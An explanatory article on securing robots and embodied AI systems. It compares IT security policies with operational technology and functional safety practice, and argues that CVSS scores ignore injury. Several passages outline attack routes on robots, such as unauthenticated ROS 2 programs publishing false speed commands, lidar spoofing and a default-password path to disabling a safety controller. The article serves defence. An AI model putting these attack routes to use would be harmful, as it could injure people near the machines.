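# Securing robots and other embodied AI systems: what generic IT security policies miss and which controls close the gap

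## What a robot is made of, and what an IT security policy protects

An embodied AI system is a machine that senses its surroundings, decides with AI software and acts physically. Self-driving vehicles, drones, warehouse pickers and humanoids all qualify. People usually call these systems robots, but Feng, Zhang and colleagues note in *From bits to atoms* (2026) that the word also covers machines that only replay fixed movements or follow a human at the controls.

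Securing a robot means protecting the data it collects, as with any computer, and also stopping an intruder from moving it in ways that injure people. An organisation that buys a robot usually already has an IT security policy, a set of written rules for protecting its information, accounts, computers and networks. Its writers mostly had laptops, servers and customer records in mind. Where the policy falls short depends on how a robot works.

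### From an instruction to a movement

Suppose someone in a stockroom tells a humanoid robot to bring the box. Microphones pick up the words. Cameras supply images of the room, a lidar (a laser that measures distances) may add a three-dimensional map, and sensors in the joints measure the position of the robot's own limbs (proprioception). From this data, perception software detects a box on the second shelf and a person standing beside it. Planning software splits the request into steps, such as walking to the shelf, gripping the box and carrying it back. Motion control converts each step into positions and forces for individual joints, and the motors move them.

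Then the sensors read the world again, because the movement has changed it. The weight of the box has shifted the robot's balance, and the person may have stepped closer. This sense-decide-act loop runs continuously, and each pass starts from the results of the previous one.

Older robots had separately engineered software for each stage. Many newer ones merge several stages into a vision-language-action model, a neural network that developers first train on images and text from the web and then train further to output movements. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, describe the usual form. At time *t* the model takes in camera images, the instruction and the state of the robot's body, and it returns a "chunk" of the next *H* actions in one go. (Researchers call such a model a "policy", which invites confusion with the written kind.)

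The stages run at very different speeds. *Introducing Helix 02*, from the humanoid maker Figure, describes a slow system that interprets the scene and language, a faster one that sets targets for every joint 200 times a second, and a third that keeps the robot balanced and commands the motors 1,000 times a second. In the company's demonstration, a robot unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in four minutes, which would take about 240,000 rounds of motor commands, too many for a person to approve one by one. Human approval therefore has to happen when the robot receives a request or starts a new step, and any limit that must hold during movement, such as a speed limit, has to be enforced automatically.

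The humanoid in *Beyond Decoupled Control* (2026) predicts chunks of movement ten times a second, stores them in a buffer and sends targets to its balance controller fifty times a second, so some of its motion is always based on a slightly old view of the room. Part of the model may also run remotely. Kadam and Parsa give the example of Gemini Robotics, which keeps its vision-language component in the cloud and only the component that produces actions on the robot, so the control loop crosses the internet.

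*What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues that small errors in perception can grow around the control loop as planning and movement build on them, without any single part failing outright. It also argues that the same action can be safe or dangerous depending on the physical situation. An arm swing that is harmless in an empty aisle can break a wrist in an occupied one, and software that inspects the command without data on where people are cannot tell the two cases apart.

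### The connections around the loop

A robot's software is usually a collection of small programs that exchange messages over an internal network. ROS 2, the second version of the Robot Operating System, is an open-source set of libraries and tools for building robots this way. Its designers built it on a messaging standard called the Data Distribution Service (DDS). As the vendor RTI explains in *What is DDS?*, a program publishes data to a named topic, and the programs that subscribe to that topic receive it.

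Programs in ROS 2 exchange data through named topics, such as one for camera images and another for target speeds. According to the ROS 2 documentation, the programs find each other without a central directory. This makes it easy to add a new camera or gripper, but also an unauthorized program. DDS, the middleware that carries the messages, can verify a program's identity, restrict the topics it may use and encrypt the traffic, but ROS 2 leaves all of these features off by default, according to *ROS 2 DDS-Security integration* (Fazzari, 2019). Feng and colleagues describe how an unverified program can then join the network and publish a false speed command that makes a motor exceed its safe limits. A better-behaved AI model would not prevent this, because the model plays no part in the attack.

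Other connections lead out of the machine. Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, took apart a Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid, and mapped its links to the outside. They make a reasonable checklist for other robots:

- Bluetooth, through which a phone standing nearby can reach the robot, typically to set it up.
- A phone app, which exchanges data with the robot over the technology that web browsers use for video calls.
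- The maker's cloud, a group of internet servers that helps the app find the robot and receives telemetry, the data about its state or surroundings that a robot sends automatically.
- An update service, which installs new software over the internet.
- Remote operation, in which a person somewhere else drives the robot.

A command path is any route by which an instruction can reach the motors, such as the app or the remote operator. The update service is easier to overlook because it never sends an order to raise the arm, but whoever controls it can replace the software that determines when the arm rises. The maker's cloud service warrants similar scrutiny. Robots that share a maker's cloud service, credentials or software form a fleet, and a flaw in the shared part can expose all of them, even those whose owners made no mistakes.

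### What the policy is for

The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines an information security policy as the rules and practices that prescribe "how an organization manages, protects, and distributes information". In practice, such a policy specifies who may have an account, how quickly staff must install security updates, which data they must encrypt and whom they must tell after a breach.

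The policy takes effect through controls, which are technical or organisational measures that lower a stated risk, such as a second login factor, a locked server room or a quarterly review of accounts. This use of "control" is unrelated to motion control in robotics.

NIST's introduction to information security lists confidentiality, integrity and availability as the three aims of security controls. All three apply to a robot, but they mean something different than they do for an IT system.

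| Aim | For a customer database | For a robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality: only entitled people get the information | Outsiders cannot read customers' addresses | Outsiders cannot watch the camera feed or copy the map of the workshop |
| Integrity: nobody alters data or systems without authority | An intruder cannot change a customer's bank details | An intruder cannot change the target position, the speed limit or the software that enforces it |
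| Availability: people can use the system when they need it | Staff can open a record during a call | The arm responds on time, and its stop function works on every occasion |

A security manager could fairly object that general IT frameworks already cover hijacking and physical injury. NIST's definition of integrity includes "system integrity", which a system has when it performs its intended function free from unauthorised manipulation, so a hijacked robot arm is plainly an integrity failure. FIPS 199, the US federal standard for rating how much damage a security failure would do, includes loss of life in its highest impact level.

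The objection is right that the vocabulary can cover robots, but organisations adapt these frameworks to their own needs and may lose the part about physical harm when they do. Clayton State University's *fips 199* page quotes the federal wording on death and life-threatening injury, says the scheme does not scale well to a university, and begins writing the university's own impact levels. That is sensible for a campus full of student records, but if the campus then buys delivery robots, it needs to check whether its scale still includes injury.

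Robots can also cause harm that confidentiality, integrity and availability don't cover, however broadly a policy defines them. An authorised user can send a genuine command over an encrypted link to a robot running unaltered software, and the robot can still hit and injure someone because its model estimated the distance wrongly. Freedom from injury is a separate property, and engineers in other fields have worked on it for decades.

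### Two older disciplines

Operational technology (OT) means computers and networks that monitor or control physical equipment, such as power stations, waterworks, production lines and the heating in an office block. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), which NIST began to revise in January 2026, contrasts the purpose of IT, to "manage data", with that of OT, to "control physical world".

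Much ordinary IT practice is hard to apply to moving equipment. Rebooting a misbehaving office server is fine, but rebooting a controller in the middle of a process may not be. IT departments install updates quickly and often automatically, while OT engineers test them thoroughly first and may plan the outage weeks ahead. OT components commonly last ten to fifteen years, compared with three to five for IT components, so some outlast the support for their software. A screen that locks after five idle minutes is good practice in an office but a hazard on the panel a worker needs to halt a machine, and NIST states that "Any security measure that impairs safety is unacceptable."

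A robot fits the definition of operational technology (OT), but it differs from typical OT equipment such as a pump, which is fixed in place and has no microphone. A humanoid walks through offices with several cameras running and acts on spoken requests, so it raises all of the IT department's concerns about data as well as the plant engineer's concerns about motion.

The second discipline is functional safety. Its practitioners try to prevent harm from random hardware failures and systematic software faults, under standards such as IEC 61508. They list the hazards, identify the safety functions, and set how reliable each function must be. A safety function is one whose failure would raise the risk of injury, such as a speed limit or a stop that a nearby person triggers. For each failure, they also choose a safe state, which the machine must enter to avoid injuring anyone. An arm holding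 an engine block, for example, may have to brake and keep its grip instead of switching off.

In process plants, engineers traditionally built the safety system separately from the ordinary controller, with its own sensors and logic and no connection between the two, so that a problem in one could not spread to the other. NIST notes that some modern designs let the two systems communicate. This is convenient but weakens the separation. Robot designers face the same choice, and may be tempted to run the function that stops the robot when it detects a person on the same computer that handles the phone app.

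Functional safety is also only the oldest of three layers. Feng and colleagues describe two later ones. The first limits contact force and came in with robots that work beside people. The second, which is much less settled, deals with hazards that arise from a robot's own decisions when every component is working. Each layer adds to the ones before it, so a robot with a capable model still needs brakes.

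All of this concerns safety, which is protection from accidents, while security is protection from adversaries. The two are easy to confuse (Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both), and their outcomes overlap. If somebody fires a laser at a lidar and the vehicle brakes for an obstacle that does not exist, that is both a security incident and a safety incident. An unlucky reflection could cause the same false detection.

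The methods differ, though, because attacks don't happen at random as accidents do. A safety engineer can fit two sensors and reason that both will rarely fail in the same hour, but an attacker who can fool one may be able to fool both, and will choose when to do it. NIST similarly notes that redundancy in industrial control systems may not be a sufficient defence against a malicious attack. A safety certificate based on failure rates therefore doesn't establish what happens when someone is trying to cause the failure.

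### Threats to data and threats through motion

A data-centric threat exposes information, alters it or makes it unavailable. A cyber-physical threat changes what a machine physically does by interfering with software, data or communications. Counting only collisions would miss some of the harm that cyber-physical threats can cause. The World Economic Forum's *AI is interacting with the real world* describes a hypothetical pharmacy warehouse where someone has subtly reprogrammed the picking robot to put the wrong medicines into correctly labelled containers, which harms patients.

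Robots face both kinds of threat, and three problems cover most of the ground.

Sensor data leakage is the exposure of what a robot sees, hears, maps or measures to someone not entitled to it. It is the closest of the three to ordinary IT work, and an existing policy will address it to some extent. But while a database holds what people entered, a robot that crosses a building to fetch a box may record faces, conversations, whiteboards and the floor plan on the way, and telemetry can send some of that to the maker without any break-in.

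Remote actuation means making a robot move or operate a tool by sending it a command from elsewhere. It is often a legitimate feature, since remote operators and phone apps depend on it. It becomes dangerous when an unauthorized person can use it, or when an authorized person uses it without being able to see who is standing next to the robot. A password check addresses only the first of these risks.

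The last problem is that a compromised network or computer can make a robot physically unsafe, even when the intruder is not targeting the robot. Ransomware that slows a shared computer can delay a stop signal as effectively as a deliberate attack on the signal. The usual IT response is to isolate the infected machine and switch it off, but this can increase the danger because a humanoid needs working computers to stay upright. If it loses power while carrying a box down the aisle, it may fall on whoever is beside it.

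## Checking an IT security policy against a robot

Unlike the clause on isolating an infected machine, many clauses in a security policy suit a robot well. Reading the policy with a particular machine in mind helps to find the ones that don't. One example is a mobile robot with one arm that carries boxes through a building where people work. It uses the office Wi-Fi, and staff send it requests from a tablet.

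The table below applies the usual clauses to this robot. Their wording is illustrative. Some topics appear twice because one part of the rule works and another doesn't.

| Result | Clause, as a policy might word it | What it means for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Holds as written | Accounts: everyone has a personal account, and nobody keeps a default password | The rule suits the robot's app, its maintenance login and the maker's cloud |
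| Holds as written | Stored data: encrypt confidential files | The rule covers video and maps on the robot's disk |
| Holds as written | Backup: keep a copy of every configuration in a separate place | Staff can rebuild the robot after ransomware or a disk failure |
| Needs an addition | Asset inventory: list every device and its owner | Add command paths, software versions and safety functions |
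| Needs an addition | Data classification: label data by the harm its disclosure would do | Add a label for harm from alteration |
| Needs an addition | Encryption: encrypt all wireless traffic | Add a limit on delay and a check on who sent each command |
| Needs an addition | Logging: record logins and changes | Add commands, movements and safety stops |
| Needs an addition | Disposal: wipe the drives | Add the maker's cloud copy, paired phones and stored passwords |
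| Can cause harm | Lockout: lock an account after five wrong passwords | The operator may be unable to stop the robot |
| Can cause harm | Patching: install critical updates automatically within 14 days | The robot may restart during a task or move differently afterwards |
| Can cause harm | Penetration testing: scan every network each quarter | The scan may set a machine moving |
| Can cause harm | Containment: disconnect any suspect device at once | The robot may carry on unsupervised or stop with a load in the air |
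| Can cause harm | Restoration: return systems to the last good backup | The robot may resume an old task or use an outdated map |

### Clauses that need an addition

An ordinary inventory entry lists a serial number, an owner and a location. NIST recommends also recording the model, firmware and software versions, so that staff can match each device against newly published flaws. For a robot, the entry should also list every command path, the heaviest load it carries, its safety functions and the people on site who know how to stop it. Without these details, an analyst who sees an alert at night cannot tell whether the suspect device can knock a person over.

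Data classification usually ranks information by the damage its disclosure would do, so it would rate a robot's speed limit as harmless. Anyone who can change that limit can injure people, so the scheme needs a second label for data that only certain people may alter. For high-impact systems, NIST adds a control that restricts access to particular kinds of information, including information that supports safety functions.

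Encrypting wireless traffic is sound, but NIST adds that the encryption must not degrade the devices' performance. Older controllers may be too slow for modern encryption, in which case a separate device can handle it. Encryption also doesn't establish that a command came from someone entitled to give it, so the robot has to verify the sender as well.

Login records show who connected to the robot but not what its arm did. After an injury, investigators need the commands the robot received, the movements it made and the reason for each stop. They also need synchronised clocks to match those records with the building's door logs. NIST warns that collecting logs can slow a device or fill its disk, so the policy should require the robot to send its logs to other storage.

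Disposal rules tend to focus on disks and memory cards. A leased robot returned to its maker may still hold the Wi-Fi password and a map of the building, and wiping its drive doesn't delete the copy in the maker's cloud.

### Clauses that can injure someone

**Containment.** Suppose monitoring software notices that the robot is sending data to an unfamiliar server. The policy tells staff to disconnect suspect devices at once, so a script removes the robot from the Wi-Fi. The robot is halfway down an aisle with a box on its raised arm. What happens next depends on its design and on the intruder:

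- If the whole control loop runs on board, the robot carries on with its task. The supervisor's tablet loses contact, and the stop button on the tablet no longer works.
- If part of the AI model runs in the cloud, the robot receives no new actions. It may finish the movements in its buffer and then halt, perhaps across a fire exit with the box still in the air.
- If the intruder has already altered the robot's software, the altered software keeps running. An intruder within Bluetooth range may also keep control, because the script closed only one command path.

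NIST recommends a focused risk assessment before anyone isolates a system under attack. It also gives examples of what equipment can do by itself in a failure: alert the operator and then do nothing more, shut down safely, or keep the last setting. Keeping the last setting may suit a heating valve, but a moving robot would continue at its last speed.

A safer clause has staff bring the robot to its safe state, check that it has got there and move people away before they close every command path. Waiting also carries a risk, since an intruder who controls the arm can use the extra minute. If the robot is already moving dangerously, the nearest person should press its physical stop button without consulting the security team. This works only if the maker has designed the stop so that the robot doesn't drop its load or topple.

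**Lockout.** Lockout rules defend against password guessing, but they can also prevent an operator from stopping a robot. Suppose a robot is pressing a trolley against a worker's leg, and the only stop control within reach is on a tablet that requires a password. The operator, wearing gloves and in a hurry, mistypes the password five times, and the account locks for half an hour. An attacker could cause the same lockout in advance by entering five wrong passwords under the operator's name.

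NIST says login requirements should not hamper local emergency actions. Where operators must stay logged on, it suggests recording failed login attempts and alerting security staff instead of locking the account. Lockouts can remain for accounts not needed for continuous operation, such as an administrator's. The simplest rule for a robot is to require a password for every restart but never for a stop.

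NIST relies on physical barriers to keep strangers away from controls that have no login. A plant can put such controls in a locked room, but a robot in a shared corridor has no such barrier. *SoK* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2025), a review of humanoid security, calls humanoids "perimeter-less assets" for this reason. Anyone can walk up and press the stop button, so the organisation has to accept some nuisance stops. It should still confine the password-free stop to the machine or its immediate surroundings, because one that worked over the internet would let a distant attacker halt every robot in the building.

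**Patching.** Automatic overnight updates work well for laptops, but a robot may be working at night and could restart on a ramp. Even if it is parked on its charger, the update may replace the software that calculates its braking distance. The safety engineer tested the old version, so the next morning the robot would move among people using software that nobody on site has tested. An update can also re-enable features the owner had turned off, so NIST recommends verifying the configuration afterwards. It also recommends involving safety staff in any change that may affect safety.

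Exempting robots from patching would be a mistake because it leaves known flaws open. Southwest Research Institute's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Connected Industrial Robotics* recommends a system for prioritising patches that might affect availability and for reducing the disruption they cause. The policy can keep a 14-day deadline if staff can meet it either by installing a tested update or by closing the command path that the flaw exposes.

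**Penetration testing.** Duggan (2005), in *Penetration Testing of Industrial Control Systems*, describes a ping sweep on a network that controlled 9-foot robotic arms. A ping sweep is a routine scan that checks which addresses on a network have a device. During the sweep, one arm, whose controller had been on standby, became active and swung about 180 degrees. The person in the room happened to be out of reach. At a chip factory, a similar scan, run to compile an inventory, froze a production system and destroyed $50,000 worth of wafers. Even the policy's inventory clause can therefore cause damage if staff carry it out with an automatic scanner.

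These incidents are more than twenty years old, and a current robot with an ordinary Linux computer would probably keep working after a ping. The smaller controllers in its joints may be less robust, and vulnerability scanners send much more unusual messages than pings. NIST still recommends testing on a replica or a simulation, or during a planned outage. It also drops the requirement for an independent testing team from its controls for high-impact systems, because people with the right expertise may be hard to find.

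Duggan suggests gentler ways to get most of the same information, such as listening to existing traffic, reading the tables that network equipment already holds, or scanning a duplicate system. If manual control is possible, someone who can take over should be present during any test. A site with two identical robots can fence one off and test that one.

Restoring a robot from a backup can be dangerous even after the emergency is over. Somebody has to decide which physical state to restore. NIST gives the example of a valve that could come back fully open, fully closed or as it was before the disruption. A robot's backup may contain a map from before the shelves moved, a speed limit that has since been lowered or an unfinished task. If the robot resumes that task as soon as it starts, it may reach for a box that a person is now standing in front of. The policy should require the robot to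 start up stationary and stay that way until someone has checked its position, map and limits.

### Do generic policies miss the danger?

The harmful clauses are part of a broader case against using generic IT policies for robots. It has four premises:

1. Generic policies list information assets, so a robot appears in them as a computer that holds data.
2. They rate a loss by the data it exposes, so a robot that stores little gets a low rating however heavy it is.
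3. Their containment rules are sound only if a disconnected machine is harmless.
4. Their incident rules are sound only if staff have time to investigate before anything irreversible happens.

It would follow that an organisation can comply with every clause and still leave the risk of injury uncontrolled, or even increase it.

Simple arithmetic can test the premise about time. A robot moving at one metre per second covers 600 metres in the ten minutes an analyst might take to open an alert. The premise about information assets describes at least some real security programmes. Coalfire Certification (2026) certified a Siemens programme whose stated scope is the management and operation of "information assets and systems".

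Published support for the whole case is limited. Surve and colleagues judge traditional IT security models inadequate for robots because those models miss attacks in which compromised software leads to physical action. They base this on 89 research studies, not on organisations' policies. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging Risks from Embodied AI Require Urgent Policy Action*, also call existing policies insufficient, but they mean government policies for industrial robots and self-driving vehicles. Oruma, Colomo-Palacios and Gkioulos (2025) offer the closest support in *From Framework to Reliable Practice*, arguing that mainstream security frameworks were not designed for interactive robots in public places. They also deployed a robot receptionist at a Norwegian university college. None of these papers tested a sample of written policies, so they can't show how common the gap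 is.

A defender of the general frameworks would argue that if a policy ignores physical harm, the people who wrote it are at fault. Under those frameworks, an organisation should choose its controls according to its risks, and the federal rating standard FIPS 199 already includes loss of life among those risks.

NIST's own documents largely support this. NIST publishes a catalogue of security controls, from which organisations select those their risks require, and baselines, which are starting selections for systems of low, moderate and high impact. The OT guide contains an overlay, a set of changes and additions that adapts the catalogue to operational technology. Some of the overlay's most useful additions for a robot were already in the general catalogue. NIST adds two of these, a safe mode and a way to disconnect remote access, to all three baselines, and a third, authentication of remote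 commands, to the moderate and high ones.

The defender is right that the frameworks can accommodate robots, but the general baselines leave these controls out. A policy writer who starts from the standard selection gets no safe mode unless someone thinks about physical harm and adds one, which a busy writer may not do.

The other strong objection is that intruders rarely get in through the robot itself, as Juraj Janosik of the security company ESET says in Computer Weekly's *Why embodied AI security extends beyond the robot*. He counts unpatched flaws, weak identity controls and poorly governed software dependencies among the easiest routes. ESET sells protection against such problems, but his account is consistent with ROS 2, which leaves its identity checks off by default. A well-applied IT policy already forbids shared passwords and unauthenticated access, so it would have kept out an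 intruder who depended on them.

The receptionist robot supports this objection. Oruma and colleagues protected it with ordinary IT measures: a VPN (an encrypted connection), a firewall and restrictions on what its software could run. They also physically masked its cameras. About 85% of the 35 staff and students who tried the robot rated its cybersecurity positively, although this measures their confidence, not the robot's resistance to attack. The robot mainly presented slides and videos, so it needed rules about loads and moving arms far less than a robot that carries boxes does.

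The objection is right about what to do first. An organisation whose robots still have default passwords should change them before it debates safe states. But its policy binds its staff, not the robot's maker, and the organisation may be unable to change a password that the maker built into every unit. For some robots, there is also limited evidence of how real intruders behave. As of 2025, Surve and colleagues knew of no major publicly documented cyberattack on a humanoid.

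More importantly, the harmful clauses can injure someone even when there is no intruder. Nobody was attacking the robotic arm that swung round during the scan. A false alarm can trigger containment just as a real one does, and a typing mistake can lock out the operator.

Most of an IT policy is useful for robots, and the frameworks behind it do take injury into account. Some policies list only information assets or rate losses only by the data exposed, but an auditor can find those faults by reading the policy. Problems with the rules for disconnecting machines and investigating incidents are harder to spot because those rules are right for nearly everything else on an office network. A competent reviewer could approve them, so someone has to go through them step by step with the actual robot in mind.

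### What a supplier's security certificate covers

An organisation can run into the same gap when it relies on a supplier's certificate. In February 2026 ANYbotics, the Zurich company that makes the four-legged inspection robot ANYmal, announced its certification under ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for information security management systems. It is the first developer of four-legged robots to be certified, according to SecurityBrief UK's *ANYbotics gains ISO 27001 for industrial robot security* (2026). The certificate covers the processes by which the company assesses its information risks, assigns responsibility, and chooses and reviews controls. It is not a safety approval for a product.

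ANYbotics (2026) reports that it passed the audit on its first attempt with no non-conformities. It says it protects maps, inspection results and other data from capture on site to storage. For a chemical plant worried about its layout leaking, this is more useful evidence than an unaudited promise.

The announcement does not cover how the robot stops, who can command it remotely or what it does if it loses its connection on a staircase. This doesn't mean ANYmal is weak on these points. The auditors may have examined relevant controls, such as who can log in to the company's systems, but a certified management system doesn't establish how a robot behaves physically. ANYbotics says that certification "minimizes in-depth risk assessments" for customers. That is reasonable for questions about how the supplier handles data, but a customer still has to assess how the robot moves.

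The certificate itself is more informative than a press release. For example, DBR77 Robotics (2026) has published a certificate that lists the company, the activities in scope and the version of its Statement of Applicability, which records the controls the company has adopted and why. The scope covers automation projects and the design of software and connected devices, but doesn't mention robots. A buyer should therefore ask for both the scope and the statement, and check whether they include the robot's software, the cloud service and remote operation.

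Separate rules apply to the machine. From 20 January 2027, the EU's Machinery Regulation will require that machinery not become hazardous even if someone gains unlawful access to it, according to the Innovation Sandbox for AI's *Autonomous inspection robots*, a report from a Canton of Zurich project that used ANYmal as its example. The regulation will also require an outside body to assess safety functions that depend on certain kinds of machine learning. According to the report, this will probably apply to most autonomous inspection robots because they typically use machine learning to avoid collisions.

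A buyer needs both a security certificate for how the supplier handles information and a conformity assessment for the machine. Neither covers the buyer's site, where its staff decide who may operate the robot and whether a security alert should disconnect it mid-task.

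## Rating the risk when a security flaw can cause injury

Decisions about which flaw to fix first, and whether to disconnect a robot in the middle of a task, depend on how the robot could injure people nearby. IT departments usually work from a list of known flaws, each with a published score, and fix the highest-scoring first. With a robot, it is safer to start from the injuries it could cause and work back to the flaws that could lead to them, because the published scores don't reflect who is near the machine.

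IEC 61508, the functional safety standard, has the same order. Engineers analyse the hazards first. If a malicious or unauthorised action is reasonably foreseeable, they then analyse the security threats. If they identify any threats, they look for vulnerabilities and write security requirements. *An Introduction to Robot System Cybersecurity* (Zhu, Rass and colleagues, 2021) quotes the relevant clauses.

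### From a harmful movement to a required protection

For the box-carrying robot, the work could go like this:

1. List every harmful movement and every harmful exposure of data. The robot could drive into someone, swing its arm into a face, drop a box on a foot or park across a fire exit. It could also send out a map of the building. A disabled stop function belongs on the list too, although nothing moves at the moment someone disables it.
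2. For each entry, trace the command and data paths that could produce it, from the point where an outsider could get in to the motor or the file.
3. Rate each path on how bad the harm would be, how often people are within the robot's reach, and how easily someone could carry out the attack.
4. Set the protection that the rating calls for, then rate the path again with that protection in place.

Tracing is the step most likely to turn up surprises. Zhu and colleagues describe a factory transport robot, the MiR-100, that could seriously injure a person in a collision. Its laser scanners and safety controller cut power to the motors when something gets too close. Although the safety controller was a separate device, no barrier stood between it and the robot's Wi-Fi, and both had default passwords. Someone within Wi-Fi range could have altered the safety program so that the robot still detected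 obstacles but no longer stopped for them. According to the flaw's record in GCVE, a public vulnerability database, the robot would have kept navigating as normal, so staff might have noticed nothing until it hit someone. The maker has since fixed the flaw.

An analyst who rates a default Wi-Fi password alone will probably give it a routine priority. The rating should therefore cover the whole attack path, from the password to the robot's movement. An attacker has to complete every step, so the path is only as easy as its hardest step, and closing one step prevents the movement if no other path leads to it.

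IEC 61508 supplies a usable scale for the severity of injuries. "Negligible" means minor injuries at worst, "marginal" means major injuries to one or more people, "critical" means one death and "catastrophic" means several. Exposed data needs a separate rating. If an analyst averages the two ratings, a robot that can break someone's leg but stores no valuable data is rated a moderate risk.

### How CVSS arrives at a number

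A published flaw's score usually comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Many records still use version 3.1, whose base score adds exploitability and impact. Exploitability depends on where the attacker has to be, how complicated the attack is, what access it requires beforehand and whether a user has to do something. Impact depends on the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability, and the analyst rates each as none, low or high.

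Every answer has a fixed weight. *Towards an open standard for assessing the severity of robot security vulnerabilities* (Mayoral Vilches, Gil-Uriarte and colleagues, 2018) lists the weights for version 3.0, which version 3.1 kept. Suppose a flaw lets anyone within Bluetooth range send motion commands without logging in, with a high impact on all three aims. Being nearby has a weight of 0.62, a simple attack 0.77, and needing no login and no user action 0.85 each. A high impact has a weight of 0.56, which the formula below subtracts from 1 to give 0.44.

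Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.62 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 2.84

Impact = 6.42 × (1 − 0.44 × 0.44 × 0.44) = 5.87

Base score = 2.84 + 5.87 = 8.71, which CVSS rounds up to 8.8

The calculation has no term for injury, the robot's weight and speed, or the people around it. This flaw therefore scores 8.8 in a desk toy, a window-cleaning robot and a humanoid working beside people.

Real records also show this. The listing site releasealert.dev gives the same severity score, 9.8, to two flaws in MiR robots recorded by GCVE. One is a default password on the safety controller, which an attacker could use to disable the function that stops the robot near people. The other is a set of insecure default settings in a desktop operating system.

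A defender of CVSS could say it was never meant to rank risks at a particular site. *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023), published by FIRST, the association of security teams that maintains the standard, describes CVSS as a way to communicate the characteristics and severity of software vulnerabilities. Users can adjust a score by stating how much confidentiality, integrity and availability each matter to them.

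Here, this can lower a score but not raise it. If the toy's owner marks all three aims as unimportant, its score falls to 6.9. If the humanoid's owner marks all three as highly important, its score stays at 8.8, because the flaw's impact is already at the formula's cap. Mayoral Vilches and colleagues found similarly little room to raise the score of a flaw in a plug-in car device that could let an attacker crash the car. The flaw scored 7.6, or 8.8 if the analyst counted effects beyond the vulnerable component.

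They also object to the weight of only 0.2 for attacks that require touching the machine. That weight makes sense for a server in a locked room, but it also applies to a robot that stands in a public corridor with an open port. If the attacker in the Bluetooth example had to plug in a cable instead, the robot's score would drop to 6.8.

### What the newer scores add

CVSS 4.0, released in November 2023, deals with safety in two places. One is a supplemental field called Safety, which the maker can fill in. CERT/CC's *Safety*, from the vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, lists the field's two values as "Negligible" and "Present", the latter for consequences that IEC 61508 would call marginal, critical or catastrophic. According to *Common Vulnerability Scoring System Version 4.0*, supplemental fields do not affect the final score. A missing value does not mean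 there is no safety impact, according to the standard's text as quoted in Docs.rs' *cvss 2.2.0*, the documentation for a scoring library.

When the organisation using the robot adapts the score to its own site, it can choose "Safety" as the value for damage to integrity or availability beyond the vulnerable system. CERT/CC's *CVSS v4 Equivalence Set EQ4* reserves this value for cases where exploiting the flaw could predictably injure a person. The value does affect the final score, so version 4.0 can separate the humanoid from the toy if someone at the site makes the adjustment. A team that sorts its work by the published base score will still miss the difference. The value is also the same for a broken leg as for several deaths.

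The Robot Vulnerability Scoring System (RVSS), which Mayoral Vilches and colleagues proposed in 2018, includes safety in its impact calculation. It also distinguishes a robot's internal network from its external one, distinguishes levels of physical access, and accounts for how long ago someone first reported the flaw. The team worked at Alias Robotics and IOActive, which sell security services, but the arithmetic supports their criticism of CVSS.

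They want a separate safety assessment for each robot, which is sensible but means that one published score can't serve every owner. Buyers also can't count on receiving an RVSS score with a security notice. Alias Robotics' own database of flaws, which *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database* describes, generated the public record for the MiR safety controller, and that record carries a CVSS score.

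### The same flaw on three robots

A site can get a more useful ranking from a short rule, as long as it writes the rule down before rating anything. The rule below is an example.

The worst credible injury sets the starting priority: low for negligible, medium for marginal, high for critical and urgent for catastrophic. The priority goes up one step if people are within the robot's reach most of the time it runs, and down one step if they seldom are. Negligible injuries always stay low priority. The priority also drops one step if the attack needs something hard to get, such as an administrator's password. That reduction doesn't apply here, because anyone within Bluetooth range can attack all three robots.

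| Robot and place | CVSS 3.1 | Worst credible injury | People within reach | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy on a desk | 8.8 | Negligible: a pinched finger | Most of the time | Low |
| Window cleaner outside a fourth-floor office, with no safety rope | 8.8 | Critical: it falls on a passer-by | Seldom | Medium |
| Humanoid in a shared stockroom | 8.8 | Marginal: it breaks a colleague's arm | Most of the time | High |

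The humanoid now comes first. Its case is close to a real one. *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (The Hacker News, 2026) covers two flaws in a commercial humanoid, and an attacker can start exploiting one of them over Bluetooth.

The ranking depends heavily on the site. If the window cleaner hangs above a café terrace where people sit all day, it becomes urgent and overtakes the humanoid. On the inside of a ground-floor window, it drops to low. Competent people could also disagree about the humanoid. One might judge that a heavy machine could kill someone by toppling onto their head, which would make it urgent too. A manager can use a written scale to see what such a disagreement is about, even though the scale doesn't settle it.

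The order changes again when the machines are ranked by confidentiality risk. TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (October 2026) described how a researcher could access 13 million conversations recorded by small consumer robots. A toy with a microphone on a director's desk may pose the greatest confidentiality risk of the three machines, so it needs protection even though it can barely hurt anyone.

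Whichever rating is high should determine the protection. Until the maker supplies a fix for the humanoid, staff could switch off its Bluetooth or keep people out of its reach. Afterwards, they could set it to accept motion commands only from verified senders. The window cleaner needs a rope and a cordon below, which reduce the risk without changing its software. The toy's fix can wait for the next routine update if only its motors are affected, but not if strangers can listen through it. The IEC 62443 standards express required protection as security levels, defined by the kind of attacker a system must withstand.

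### What a count of robot flaws can tell an organisation

There is more public data on how attackers could reach robots than on what happens to people afterwards. On 2 December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, which has ties to the hacker conference DEF CON, opened a public database of known flaws in robots, drones and their AI software. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) gives the results of the first analysis, which used data up to 16 November.

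| Finding | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All products: attackable over a network or from nearby | 897 of 1,134 | 79.1% |
| Robots only: attackable over a network with neither login nor user action | 167 of 255 | 65.5% |
| Robots only: confirmed evidence of a fix | 127 of 255 | 49.8% |
| Robots only: possible serious effects on physical safety | 81 of 255 | 31.8% |

The 79% figure mostly describes other products, because fewer than a quarter of the assessed records are specific to robots. The figure on logins is more relevant to a robot's owner and supports putting identity checks near the top of the list. The figure on fixes is worrying compared with the 90% for AI software, although some of the other 128 robot flaws may have fixes that nobody has publicly confirmed.

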